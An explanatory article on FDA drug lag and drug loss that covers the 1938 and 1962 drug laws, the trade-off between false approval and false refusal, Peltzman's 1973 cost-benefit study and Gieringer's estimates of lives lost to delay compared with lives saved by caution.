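# Drug lag and the hidden cost of conservative approval rules

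## What is drug lag, and which two mistakes can an approval rule make?

Drug lag is how much later a useful drug reaches patients than it would under another approval rule or in another country. Drug loss is a related term for useful drugs that never reach patients because approval costs so much that a company stops developing them or never submits them. Both terms are used in a dispute about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. The FDA's evidence requirements protect people from dangerous and useless drugs, but they take years to meet, and some patients die in those years. Economists, physicians and regulators have disagreed for about half a century about which effect is larger.

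### How a drug reaches the US market

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the animal results and its study plans. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to decide whether the trials can begin, and they seldom put them on hold. Human testing normally runs through three phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives their usual size and length.

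In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, mostly healthy volunteers, for several months to find out how much the body tolerates. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, where researchers treat up to several hundred people who have the disease for several months to two years. Phase 2 trials add safety data and help researchers plan the next trials, but they are too small to show whether the drug helps. Only about a third of drugs continue to Phase 3, where researchers design the trials to demonstrate a benefit. These trials enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and last one to four years, and 25% to 30% of drugs get past them. So of every hundred drugs that enter human trials, six or seven get through all three phases.

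The company then files a New Drug Application, which contains everything from the animal data to the Phase 3 results. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the file for review. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, physicians and statisticians examine the trial results, pharmacologists examine the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. A senior official makes the decision. The review takes 6 to 10 months and can end in a request for more studies, at which point some companies give up.

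The review is therefore the short part of the wait. Speeding it up could now save months at most, while changing the evidence the FDA requires could save years.

### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 an American company sold the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and 107 people died. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA could hold an application back for only 60 days at a time, and if a reviewer let the deadline pass, the drug could go on sale. Today a drug stays off the market until an official approves it.

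The second law followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for anxiety, sleeplessness and morning sickness. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024), an essay highly critical of the FDA, reports that mothers who had taken the drug gave birth to more than 10,000 deformed babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. Many of the children had hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk.

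Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA. She found testimonials where she expected proper studies, so for over a year she asked the company for more information each time the 60-day review period ran out. In December 1960 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked the drug to nerve damage. Kelsey, who had earlier worked on drugs that cross the placenta, then also asked for animal studies showing that thalidomide would not harm a fetus. Doctors abroad linked the drug to birth deformities in November 1961, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following March. By then it had distributed "experimental" tablets to tens of thousands of American patients. The usual count of American victims is 17, though Hooper and Henderson give 12.

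Senator Estes Kefauver had pushed without success for more than two years for a drug bill, much of which concerned prices and patents. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. By October Congress had passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments and President Kennedy had signed them. The amendments introduced the efficacy requirement, under which companies had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. Companies also had to report side effects to the FDA and get consent from people in trials.

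Both sides of the drug-lag debate use the thalidomide story. Defenders of strict approval say that a reviewer who refused to accept thin evidence spared hundreds or thousands of American children from harm. Critics reply that she did it under the 1938 law, which didn't require proof of efficacy. Hooper and Henderson rightly argue that the later efficacy requirement addressed a problem thalidomide didn't have, since the drug did calm people and relieve morning sickness but was dangerous.

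They are less convincing about Kelsey herself. They write that she delayed the application because she had lost some of the company's papers. Their evidence is the recollection of one man, whom they describe as her colleague at the drug maker Lederle after her long FDA career. But Kelsey stayed at the FDA until she retired in 2005, at ninety, so the recollection is hard to accept as told.

Hooper and Henderson also quote two drug researchers who believe that thalidomide would have passed even under the 1962 rules, because the usual laboratory rodents did not show the defect. If so, the United States escaped because Kelsey's questions delayed approval until doctors elsewhere had discovered the harm. Delay can be useful because it allows time for such information to arrive, but people abroad take a bad drug first, and people at home have to wait for a good one.

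### False approval and false refusal

A reviewer has to answer yes or no without knowing for certain what a drug does. There are four possible results.

| | The drug would do net good | The drug does not work, or does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA approves** | Correct approval | False approval (Type I error) |
| **FDA refuses** | False refusal (Type II error) | Correct refusal |

Approving a pill that has no effect is also a false approval, even if the pill is safe, because patients pay for it and may take it instead of something that would have helped them. The efficacy requirement addresses this kind of false approval.

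The approval threshold is the strength of evidence a regulator requires to approve a drug. Given the same trial results, a stricter threshold means fewer false approvals but more false refusals, and a looser one means the reverse. Larger and better trials can reduce both errors, but they cost money and take time.

The FDA's traditional requirement of two successful trials illustrates the trade-off. According to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, an inert substance has about a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. The second figure is the first squared (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625), assuming that luck in one trial doesn't affect luck in the other.

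Requiring a second trial also makes it more likely that an effective drug is refused. If, for example, a trial detects an effective drug's benefit nine times in ten, the drug has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of passing two trials, and the chance of a false refusal rises from 10% to 19%. The second trial therefore keeps about 244 more of every 10,000 inert drugs off the market, but also 900 more of every 10,000 effective ones. Whether it is worth requiring depends on how many of the candidates are inert and how much harm each error does.

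The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but does not specify two trials. For decades, the FDA interpreted this as at least two studies. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works in the body or results from similar drugs. Roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the past five years were approved based on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one.

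The FDA's current rule is not entirely clear. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the default. Both men have since left. In June the agency issued a draft guidance that treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine path to approval, but Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) notes that the draft does not explicitly endorse a one-trial default. The acting commissioner has also written that FDA policy is in the agency's guidance database, and that an earlier article by Makary and Prasad did not communicate policy.

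The FDA accepts that rejecting or delaying an effective drug is harmful. In its notice of the draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency says that in some critical settings it is willing to tolerate more uncertainty about whether a drug works, which it balances against "the risk of rejecting or delaying the marketing of an effective therapy".

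### False refusal, delay and drug loss

Arguments about caution often confuse the harm of refusing a good drug with the harm of approving it late. Suppose a heart drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the FDA refuses it permanently, that is a false refusal, and 1,000 people die each year until an equally good treatment arrives. If the FDA approves it two years later than it might have, the delay causes about 2,000 deaths, which end once the drug is approved. The table above leaves out this kind of delay because the final decision was correct, and the table covers only what the FDA decided, not when.

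Drug loss happens inside companies. Managers compare a drug's likely sales with the cost of getting it approved. Mondaq reports estimates that one large late-stage trial can cost between $30 million and $150 million. If the drug looks unprofitable, the company stops work and the FDA never receives an application. Hooper and Henderson write that one of them has sat in company meetings and recommended ending work on drugs for brain cancer, ovarian cancer, melanoma and hemophilia. This firsthand account helps explain how drugs are lost, but it doesn't show how many of those drugs would have worked or how many the companies would have kept under a looser rule.

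The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait for drugs that companies have already submitted, but would do little for drugs that companies shelved because the trials cost too much. Accepting one trial instead of two would shorten the wait and rescue some shelved drugs, but it would also let more ineffective drugs through.

Comparisons between countries also need care. When a drug goes on sale in Britain two years before the United States, part of the gap may come from the company's choice of where to apply first.

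### Why some victims are easier to count

Doctors could identify the children whom thalidomide harmed because the injury was so rare that a cluster of cases stood out, and a mother could often say what she had taken and when. Even so, the American count is uncertain, with 17 confirmed cases and dozens more suspected.

Nobody can draw up such a list for a delayed drug. If a heart drug saves two patients in every hundred who take it, then for any one person who died waiting, it is very likely that the drug would have made no difference. The deaths exist only as a total that someone has to calculate. In its simplest form the calculation is

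lives lost = N × u × r × T

where N is the number of patients a year, u is the share of them who would have taken the drug, r is the reduction in their risk of dying and T is the delay in years. With 100,000 patients, half of them treated, a reduction of two percentage points and a delay of two years, the answer is 2,000. Halve the share treated and it falls to 1,000. T is itself a judgement, since it depends on when the drug would have arrived under some other rule. For drug loss the position is worse, because a drug that a company abandoned early has no Phase 3 result from which to take r. Hooper and Henderson believe that a lack of good new drugs often hurts orders of magnitude more people than dangerous drugs do, and any such claim about lives lost rests on sums of this kind.

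Some victims of false approval are also hard to find. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear in only about a quarter of trials with 3,000 people, even if everyone in them took the drug. If the harm is a common event such as a heart attack, doctors may not connect it with the drug even after millions of prescriptions, and researchers then have to estimate the number of victims statistically too. This happened with Vioxx, an arthritis drug that raised the risk of heart attack.

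### The same two errors in a decision market

Governments could use a similar rule to choose policies. In a decision market, traders price an outcome, such as average income, in two markets, one conditional on a government adopting a proposal and the other conditional on its not doing so. The difference between the two prices can guide the choice. Under futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, voters would choose the measure of welfare and markets would choose the policies expected to raise it. An AI system could supply the forecasts instead of traders. A status-quo default means that nothing changes unless a proposal passes its test, and an adoption margin is the amount by which the proposal's forecast must beat the status quo. Because forecasts are sometimes wrong, a government that follows such a rule can adopt a harmful policy whose forecast was too high (a false approval)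 or reject a good one whose forecast was too low (a false refusal). The margin causes further refusals. With a margin of 2%, a policy that would raise welfare by 1% fails even when the forecast is perfect. Good policies can be delayed or lost too, as when a proposal passes only on the third attempt, or when nobody drafts it because the margin looks out of reach.

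## Did the 1962 law slow new drugs, and did consumers lose by it?

The number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. Economists agree that the number fell but disagree about why, because the thalidomide disaster frightened drug companies, doctors and patients at about the time the law changed. They also disagree about whether patients lost anything, since a law that kept only useless drugs off the market would lower the number too. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to settle both questions with data in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a summary of the case against the agency, calls his work the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA.

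### The fall in the count

Researchers usually count new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active molecule no company has sold before. This excludes new brands and new mixtures of old drugs. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, gives an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 and 17 in 1965–70, a fall of 66%. Peltzman gives 41.5 a year for 1951–62 and 16.1 for 1963–70, a fall of 61%. The choice of starting years explains much of the difference. Introductions peaked at 63 in 1959 and had dropped to 27 by the time the law passed, so Gieringer's 1955–60 average includes the peak but not the later low.

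The FDA at first replied that only trivial drugs had disappeared. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the flow of truly important drugs had been fairly steady for 22 years. The Duke University economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas disputed this in 1978 in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. They wrote that medical experts did not agree on which drugs were important, and that most academic lists and at least one earlier FDA ranking showed a decline in important new drugs.

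Their sales figures are also evidence against Schmidt. Companies introduced 233 new molecules in 1957–61, and early annual sales of those drugs made up 20% of the prescription market. In 1967–71 they introduced 76, with 5.5% of the market. If the law had removed only drugs that few doctors wanted, market share should have fallen much less than the number of new drugs, but it fell slightly more.

### Drugs that reached other countries first

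To measure delay, researchers need a second country to compare against. The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna chose Britain, which had similar medical standards and its own drug industry. According to Gieringer, their 1974 book found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to choose from because the FDA was stricter.

Five years later, Wardell's *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* updated the comparison for nine areas of medicine, covering January 1962 to March 1979. Three to four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that both countries eventually had, about twice as many had arrived first in Britain as in the United States, often years earlier. Companies introduced eleven epilepsy drugs in either country from 1960 on. None was available only in the United States, and just one arrived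 there first. American patients waited six years longer than British patients for valproate.

The United States also approved some drugs after many other countries had. It was the 51st country to approve rifampin, a tuberculosis drug, and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole. Foreign companies or institutions had developed both drugs, but the United States was also only the 15th country where doctors could prescribe the anti-inflammatory indomethacin, which an American company had developed.

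In a preliminary report in 1979, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA took an average of 34 months to approve an application, although the law allowed six. According to Gieringer, the GAO's final report in 1980 found that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four of the five foreign countries it compared.

Wardell was an open critic of the FDA, and he counted minor and major drugs equally. FDA officials argued that the missing drugs hardly mattered because Americans had adequate substitutes. Wardell replied that patients differ, so two drugs that each help half of all patients could together help everyone if they help different halves. That is possible, but we can't tell from a count of drugs how often it happens.

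Where American companies first launched their own drugs is better evidence that regulation caused part of the gap. Before 1962 they usually sold a new drug at home before exporting it. Grabowski and colleagues report that after 1962 a steadily growing share of American discoveries went on sale first in Britain, or only in Britain. An American company had little reason to start abroad unless approval there was easier.

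### Predicting the drugs that never arrived

Peltzman began by estimating how many new drugs companies would have introduced if the law had stayed the same. He assumed that companies want a certain number of molecules on the market, and that this number grows as people buy more medicine. Each year companies close part of the gap between what they want and what they have:

new drugs this year = k × (molecules wanted − molecules already on the market)

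He estimated the number wanted from prescriptions sold outside hospitals and from spending on physicians. Because a drug then took about two years to develop, he used three-year averages of both figures centred two years earlier. He fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962 and found that k was about 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation explained 80% of the variation in introductions.

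He then entered actual prescriptions and physician spending after 1962 into the equation, which predicted an average of 41 new molecules a year. Companies introduced an average of 16, about 25 fewer a year than predicted, or some 200 fewer by 1970. A second equation, based on differences between 42 groups of drugs, gave a similar result. It predicted that introductions in 1963–70 would run at 106% of their 1960–62 level, but they ran at 43%.

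The best-known objection to blaming the 1962 law is that the decline in new drugs started before it and also happened abroad. Gieringer cites Donald Kennedy, who made this argument in 1978 while he was FDA commissioner. The early start is less of a problem for Peltzman than it seems, because his equation reproduces nearly all of the drop from 63 to 27 using only prescriptions and physician spending, and then predicts a recovery that never came. But 15 observations are a weak basis for forecasting eight years ahead.

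The decline abroad is a more serious difficulty. As Grabowski and colleagues point out, his equation includes only the demand for drugs. Anything that made drugs harder to discover or develop after 1962 therefore appears in his results as an effect of the law. They discuss several possibilities:

- Chemists may have found the easier drugs in the 1950s, which produced many antibiotics, diuretics and tranquillisers, and left the diseases that they understood least.
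- Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful without any new law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing even if the whole FDA staff had "gone fishing" for a couple of years.
- Better methods of detecting poisons and birth defects may have led companies to run more safety tests for their own protection.

The economic historian Peter Temin also thought the slowdown was partly the industry's voluntary response to public demand for safer drugs. Gieringer, who believed the FDA did more harm than good, considers this a good argument and calls it perhaps the most important criticism of Peltzman's study.

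### Using Britain as a control

The economist Martin Baily had earlier tried to separate these causes using only American data. He estimated the effects of regulation and of running out of easy discoveries in the same equation, and both seemed to matter. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, the effect of running out of easy discoveries became statistically insignificant. They concluded that they needed a comparison country.

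Britain was a good comparison for the United States. Thalidomide had harmed British children, British companies read the same scientific journals, and British doctors had similar training. But Britain required no formal proof of efficacy until the Medicines Act took effect in 1971. If thalidomide or a shortage of ideas had caused the American decline, British research should have become less productive at about the same rate. The economists measured productivity as new molecules per million dollars of research spending, in constant 1963 dollars, and credited each country only with drugs its own laboratories had discovered.

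| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. So something besides American law was making drugs more expensive to discover, and an additional factor was raising the cost further in the United States. To estimate that additional effect, the economists assumed that without the law American productivity would have fallen after 1960 at the British rate of 15% a year. Using several versions of the calculation, they estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost. A company with a fixed research budget would then produce 44% to 57% fewer new drugs.

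The comparison probably makes the estimate too low, because Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. Both would have reduced British productivity and hidden part of the American effect. However, the British figures begin in 1960, so only two years represent the period before the law.

The last row of the table also fits the view that efficacy rules slow new drugs. British productivity fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, as the Medicines Act took effect, while American productivity fell by 26%. But many drugs launched in those years came from research that began well before 1971, so the act can hardly explain the whole drop.

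Other estimates of the law's effect are a little higher. Peltzman checked his result against Britain, using figures from Wardell. The United States introduced 1.13 new molecules for every British one in 1960–61 and 0.52 in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. The economist Steven Wiggins estimated in 1981 that regulation had cut introductions by 60%. Gieringer notes that Wiggins used only data from the 1970s, so his estimate does not depend on comparing the years before and after thalidomide.

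### What the missing drugs were worth

Peltzman next put a value on the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $10 for a prescription that costs $4 gets a surplus of $6. If the prescription never goes on sale, the buyer loses that $6 surplus but still has the $4 to spend on something else.

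To estimate willingness to pay, he needed a demand curve for new drugs. He took 58 cases in which new molecules had won at least 1% of the sales in a group of similar drugs, 31 of them from before the law and 27 from after it. For each case he compared the new drugs' share of prescriptions with their price relative to older drugs in the group. The share was smaller where the relative price was higher, and at any given price it was smaller after 1962. On a straight-line demand curve, the surplus is the area of a triangle:

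surplus = ½ × (price at which nobody would buy − actual price) × quantity

Before the 1962 law, demand for a new drug fell to zero when it cost 1.872 times as much as an older one. New drugs actually cost 1.199 times as much and had 12.6% of prescriptions in groups with total sales of about $1.22 billion. Consumers' benefit from them was therefore ½ × 0.673 × 0.126 × $1.22 billion, or about $52 million a year. The same calculation gives about $10 million after the law, so consumers lost about $42 million a year on each year's new drugs.

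A new drug stays on sale for many years, so this loss continues. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $42 million a year forever is equivalent to losing $420 million today. The law imposed another loss of that size every year, because each year there were fewer new drugs than there would have been without it. As a check, he estimated the loss from the rise in research costs instead and got $523 million.

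The weakest part of the calculation is the slope of the demand curve. He estimated it twice, once using price to explain quantity and once using quantity to explain price. The two estimates of buyers' sensitivity to price differed about tenfold, and he took the midpoint. His formula gives a loss of about $230 million with one slope and about $2.6 billion with the other, so his $420 million is one point in a very wide range. He himself warned readers to treat his results as orders of magnitude.

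Another objection is that sales are a poor measure of health. Gieringer points out that sellers of worthless and even harmful patent medicines often made a great deal of money. Conversely, a cheap drug that saves many lives may bring in little revenue. Peltzman left safety out of the article and conceded that his method is inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, which matter most in the argument about thalidomide and delay.

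He tried to fill the gap in a longer version of the study, where, according to Gieringer, he estimated that delays to especially effective drugs cost a further $200 million, while fewer drug injuries saved less than $50 million. Gieringer preferred to count lives directly.

### Did the law keep useless drugs off the market?

The surplus calculation assumes that buyers before 1962 knew what they were getting. But a former medical director of a drug company testified at Senator Kefauver's hearings that the industry could sell many of its failures with good promotion, and that it had new products ready by the time doctors caught on. If he was right, part of the $52 million was not a real benefit, and the law spared people from wasting money.

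Peltzman reasoned that sales of a useless drug should fall as doctors and patients learn from experience, so he compared each group of new molecules one year and four years after launch. Drugs from 1960–62 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories in both the first and fourth years, while their relative price dropped a little. Drugs from 1964–66, which had passed the efficacy test, fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of prescriptions. From the small difference in how demand changed, he calculated that buyers had wasted only $0.4 million in the first year on drugs that disappointed them.

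The test works only if users can tell whether a drug is effective. A patient with insomnia can judge a sleeping pill within a week, but a doctor who gives fifty people a drug to prevent strokes may never learn whether it prevented any. A useless drug of that kind could sell steadily for years because its users didn't know it was useless.

To meet this concern, he looked at buyers who should have known more:

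- Hospitals often bought from lists drawn up by expert committees. In their first year, the molecules from 1960–62 won 14.0% of category sales outside hospitals but only 5.6% inside, as if the experts had seen through them. By the fourth year the hospital share had doubled to 11.8%, while the outside share was 13.6%. The hospitals had come round to the ordinary doctors' view.
- Illinois and California published lists of drugs that they would pay for on behalf of patients receiving public assistance. Illinois listed 31% of the molecules from 1946–62 and 27% of those from 1964–70. For California the figures were 43% and 29%. Approval under the stricter law did not make a drug more likely to appear.
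- The American Medical Association reviewed individual drugs. Peltzman classed as doubtful any drug that the reviewers thought might be ineffective, no better than a cheaper alternative, or worse than another drug. He found 16 doubtful drugs among 80 from 1960–62, and 9 among 94 from 1964–70.

The medical association's reviews are the best evidence for the law. The doubtful share fell from 20% to just under 10%, and the number of drugs with no established benefit fell from eight to two. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Peltzman declined to conclude that the law had made useless drugs rarer, but based on these figures it probably did.

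The sums involved were still small. He estimated that people wasted $17.3 million a year on each year's doubtful drugs before the law and $3.4 million after it. The saving on each year's new drugs would be worth $139 million if that waste continued forever, or $56 million if sales of doubtful drugs faded.

The 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year. At that rate they still had about two-thirds of their initial share in the fourth year, so doctors were learning, but slowly.

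Peltzman concluded that the law had reduced waste only because it reduced new drugs of every kind. He wrote that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would probably have produced much the same data. That claim is limited because he left out new brands and mixtures of older drugs. By his own figures, these together had sales comparable to those of the new molecules, and their number fell from 298 a year to 94. The medical association was especially critical of mixtures, and he acknowledged that leaving them out might matter. His study could not detect the law's main benefit if it came from reducing these products.

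Other economists soon disputed the study. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) challenged it in the same journal, in a comment of the same title, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Leonard Schifrin and Samuel Baker criticised it before a Senate committee in 1973. According to Gieringer, these critics' complaints concerned economic method.

### The totals

People often summarise the study as finding costs of $350–450 million a year against benefits of about $100 million. Gieringer gives those figures, citing the longer version of the study. The totals in the 1973 article are slightly less favourable to the law.

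| Yearly effect, in 1970 dollars | Peltzman's 1973 article |
|---|---|
| Surplus lost on missing new drugs | $300–400 million |
| Higher prices because fewer new drugs competed | about $50 million |
| Total cost | $350–450 million |
| Waste avoided, on pessimistic assumptions | $100–150 million |
| Waste avoided, allowing for falling sales of useless drugs | less than half of that |

If the waste avoided was $50–75 million, the net cost was $275–400 million. Americans then spent about $5 billion a year on drugs, so the loss was equivalent to a tax of 5.5% to 8%. This is within the 5% to 10% range that Peltzman reported.

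The $50 million estimate for higher prices deserves little confidence. One of his equations implied that the fall in new drugs would make drug prices grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster, but price growth slowed after 1962. He instead used a smaller estimate from another equation, but that equation explained less than 4% of the variation in prices. Removing this item would not change the sign of his result.

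An earlier dissertation by James Jondrow had concluded the opposite, that the efficacy requirement was worth more to consumers than the cost of the extra testing. Gieringer objects that Jondrow left out what consumers lose by waiting for new drugs. That omission matters a great deal, because drugs that arrived late or never make up most of the cost in Peltzman's account.

Presidents' economic advisers took up Peltzman's findings quickly. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) traces them through the Economic Reports of the President for 1975, 1987 and 1989. Mulligan thinks Peltzman's greatest difficulty was working out how many of the missing drugs would have proved useless. For the same reason, the test based on sales after launch is the least secure part of Peltzman's study. Even so, the waste on useless drugs would have to be several times larger than the medical association's reviews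 suggest to cancel out the midpoint estimate of the loss.

### How much of the lag came from the law

The law probably cut the number of new drugs by about half. Estimates range from 44% to 61%, and the lowest comes from Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's comparison with Britain, which they designed to err on the low side. Research productivity fell threefold in Britain under looser rules, so the law does not explain the whole fall in the United States.

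These studies also treat the law as a single change, although it made several. It required companies to prove efficacy, gave the FDA control over human trials, and removed the deadline that had let drugs onto the market by default. None of the estimates separates the effects of these changes, so they don't show that the efficacy requirement alone cut new drugs by half.

How officials used their new powers also affected the delay. Grabowski and colleagues estimate from crude data that the average review lengthened from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Wardell reports that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. New managers then took over the responsible division and cleared most of the backlog under the same law. In 1969 one FDA reviewer stopped a company from testing whether aspirin prevents second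 heart attacks.

Wardell considered the efficacy requirement itself reasonable. He blamed the way the FDA interpreted it and the constant pressure on officials to be strict. The British record partly supports him, because American patients were still waiting longer for many drugs at the end of the 1970s even though Britain had begun requiring proof of efficacy in 1971.

### The lag since 1980

After congressional hearings in 1979, the FDA set up a faster route for important drugs. By 1985, Gieringer reports, reforms had cut the approval time for such drugs by as much as 40%, to an average of 19 months, and approvals had reached their highest level since the early 1960s. User fees, which drug companies began paying in the 1990s, shortened the wait again. The FDA now aims to finish a standard review in 10 months and a priority review, for drugs that may be a major improvement, in 6 months,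 compared with an average of 7 months in 1962. Drugs must still go through long trials before the review begins.

The United States is also now usually the first large market to approve a new drug, ahead of the European Union and Japan. Officials and doctors in Japan now worry about drug lag and drug loss there. People there blame government price cuts, demands for early trials in Japanese volunteers, and the small foreign companies that develop many new drugs but have no office in Japan. Several of these causes have little to do with how much proof of efficacy a regulator demands.

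## How many lives did delay cost, and how many did caution save?

Peltzman measured the effects of the 1962 law in dollars. In 1985 Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, tried to count lives instead. He estimated that FDA delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade, and that stricter American rules had prevented 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Both estimates come from simple arithmetic on rough data, so readers can check each step.

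### The cost of a year's delay

Gieringer took American death rates for 11 diseases in which new drugs had played a large part between 1950 and 1977. He asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of the fall in deaths from each disease the drugs had caused. He subtracted declines that were already under way and tried to exclude drugs that doctors had before 1950. He concluded that by 1977 new drugs had lowered the yearly death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people.

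If a death rate falls steadily, delaying every drug by one year keeps each year's rate as high as the previous year's would have been. Dividing the total fall by 27 years gives an average fall of 1.9 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year. His results imply a population of about 200 million, so a year's delay costs 3,700 to 7,600 lives annually, or 37,000 to 76,000 in a decade. As a formula:

lives lost per decade = (total fall in the death rate ÷ 27) × population × 10 × delay in years

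The table applies this formula to each group of diseases.

| Cause of death | Fall in yearly deaths per 100,000 credited to new drugs | Lives lost per decade for each year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 16–33 | 12,000–24,000 |
| Stroke | 23–39 | 17,000–29,000 |
| Tuberculosis | 7–14 | 5,000–10,000 |
| Eight other diseases | 4–16 | 3,000–12,000 |
| Total | 50–102 | 37,000–76,000 |

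High blood pressure and stroke make up about three-quarters of the total, because high blood pressure causes most strokes and the same drugs prevent both kinds of death. Gieringer could check the stroke figure against surveys of drug use. People with high blood pressure had 85% of strokes, and drugs cut their risk by a factor of three or four, so treating all of them would have prevented about 60% of stroke deaths. By 1976 doctors had controlled the blood pressure of 35% to 50% of these people, which should have cut stroke deaths by 21% to 30%. The table shows a fall of 16% to 27% from the 1950 rate, which is, if anything, slightly low.

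He treated tuberculosis as an optional part of his estimate, since the main drugs against it arrived in 1947. If tuberculosis is excluded, his estimate is that a one-year delay leads to 32,000 to 65,000 deaths a decade.

The last step is to multiply by the length of the delay. Reports at the time put the average approval time for important new drugs at between 8 and 19 months. Eight months at 32,000 lives per year of delay gives 21,000 lives, and 19 months at 76,000 gives 120,000. Only the high figure includes tuberculosis. Without it, the range is 21,000 to 103,000.

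### The casualties that caution prevented

To estimate the benefits of caution, Gieringer listed every new-drug accident since 1950 that had killed or disabled about 100 people or more. Three disasters in the 1960s account for most of the victims, and all three happened mainly outside the United States.

| Drug | Place and period | Reported casualties | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
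| Thalidomide | Worldwide, 1960–61 | More than 10,000 children with birth defects | FDA held back approval |
| Isoproterenol inhalers, for asthma | Britain and elsewhere, 1962–69 | 3,500 deaths of children | No company submitted the concentrated form that caused the deaths |
| Clioquinol, for diarrhoea | Japan, 1956–70 | 500 deaths and 5,700 people disabled | Already on sale, but the FDA stopped over-the-counter sales in 1961 |

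The list totals about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries in 30 years, including about 1,000 deaths and 1,000 injuries in the United States. Gieringer calculated that the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries if it had suffered casualties at the same rate as other developed countries.

That is 9,000 casualties in three decades, or 3,000 a decade. He described it as roughly one thalidomide-sized disaster every two or three decades. He credited the FDA with preventing 5,000 casualties a decade, a rounding that favours the agency, and doubled that figure to 10,000 for the worst case.

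On these numbers, delay did between two and 24 times as much harm as caution prevented.

### How far the two estimates hold

Gieringer's delay figure counts only deaths, while the safety figure combines deaths and disabling injuries. If only deaths are counted, American caution saved about 330 lives a decade, which makes the gap much wider. His delay figure is also too low because it leaves out drugs that never reached the market and people who survived a stroke they would have avoided if they had received a drug sooner.

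Adjusting for age has the opposite effect, because most people who die of stroke are old, while thalidomide and the asthma inhalers harmed children. One way to account for this is to count years of life lost. Suppose each death from delay cost 10 years of life and each casualty of a bad drug cost 70, as if every victim were a newborn who died. The low estimate of 21,000 deaths from delay would then equal 210,000 years lost, and 5,000 casualties would equal 350,000. This exaggerates the harm from bad drugs, because most of the victims lived. Even the low estimate of deaths from delay outweighs the 5,000 casualties if each death counts for more than about a quarter as much as a casualty.

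He also measured the two sides against different baselines. He credits the FDA with the casualties it prevented beyond those foreign regulators prevented. But he counts the whole American approval time, 8 to 19 months, as delay, which assumes that foreign regulators approved drugs instantly. A fairer measure is the gap of 6 to 18 months that the General Accounting Office found between the United States and four other countries. Using that gap in the formula gives 16,000 to 114,000 lives a decade, so the mistake matters little.

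Gieringer's assumption about how quickly patients begin to use a drug matters much more. He assumes that delaying approval by a year delays every later benefit by a year, and admits that this may overstate the harm from delay. His largest item, drugs for high blood pressure, shows why. In 1960–62, about a decade after the first of these drugs appeared, only 12% of Americans with the condition had it under control. The figure reached 45% or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not have brought that campaign forward by a year.

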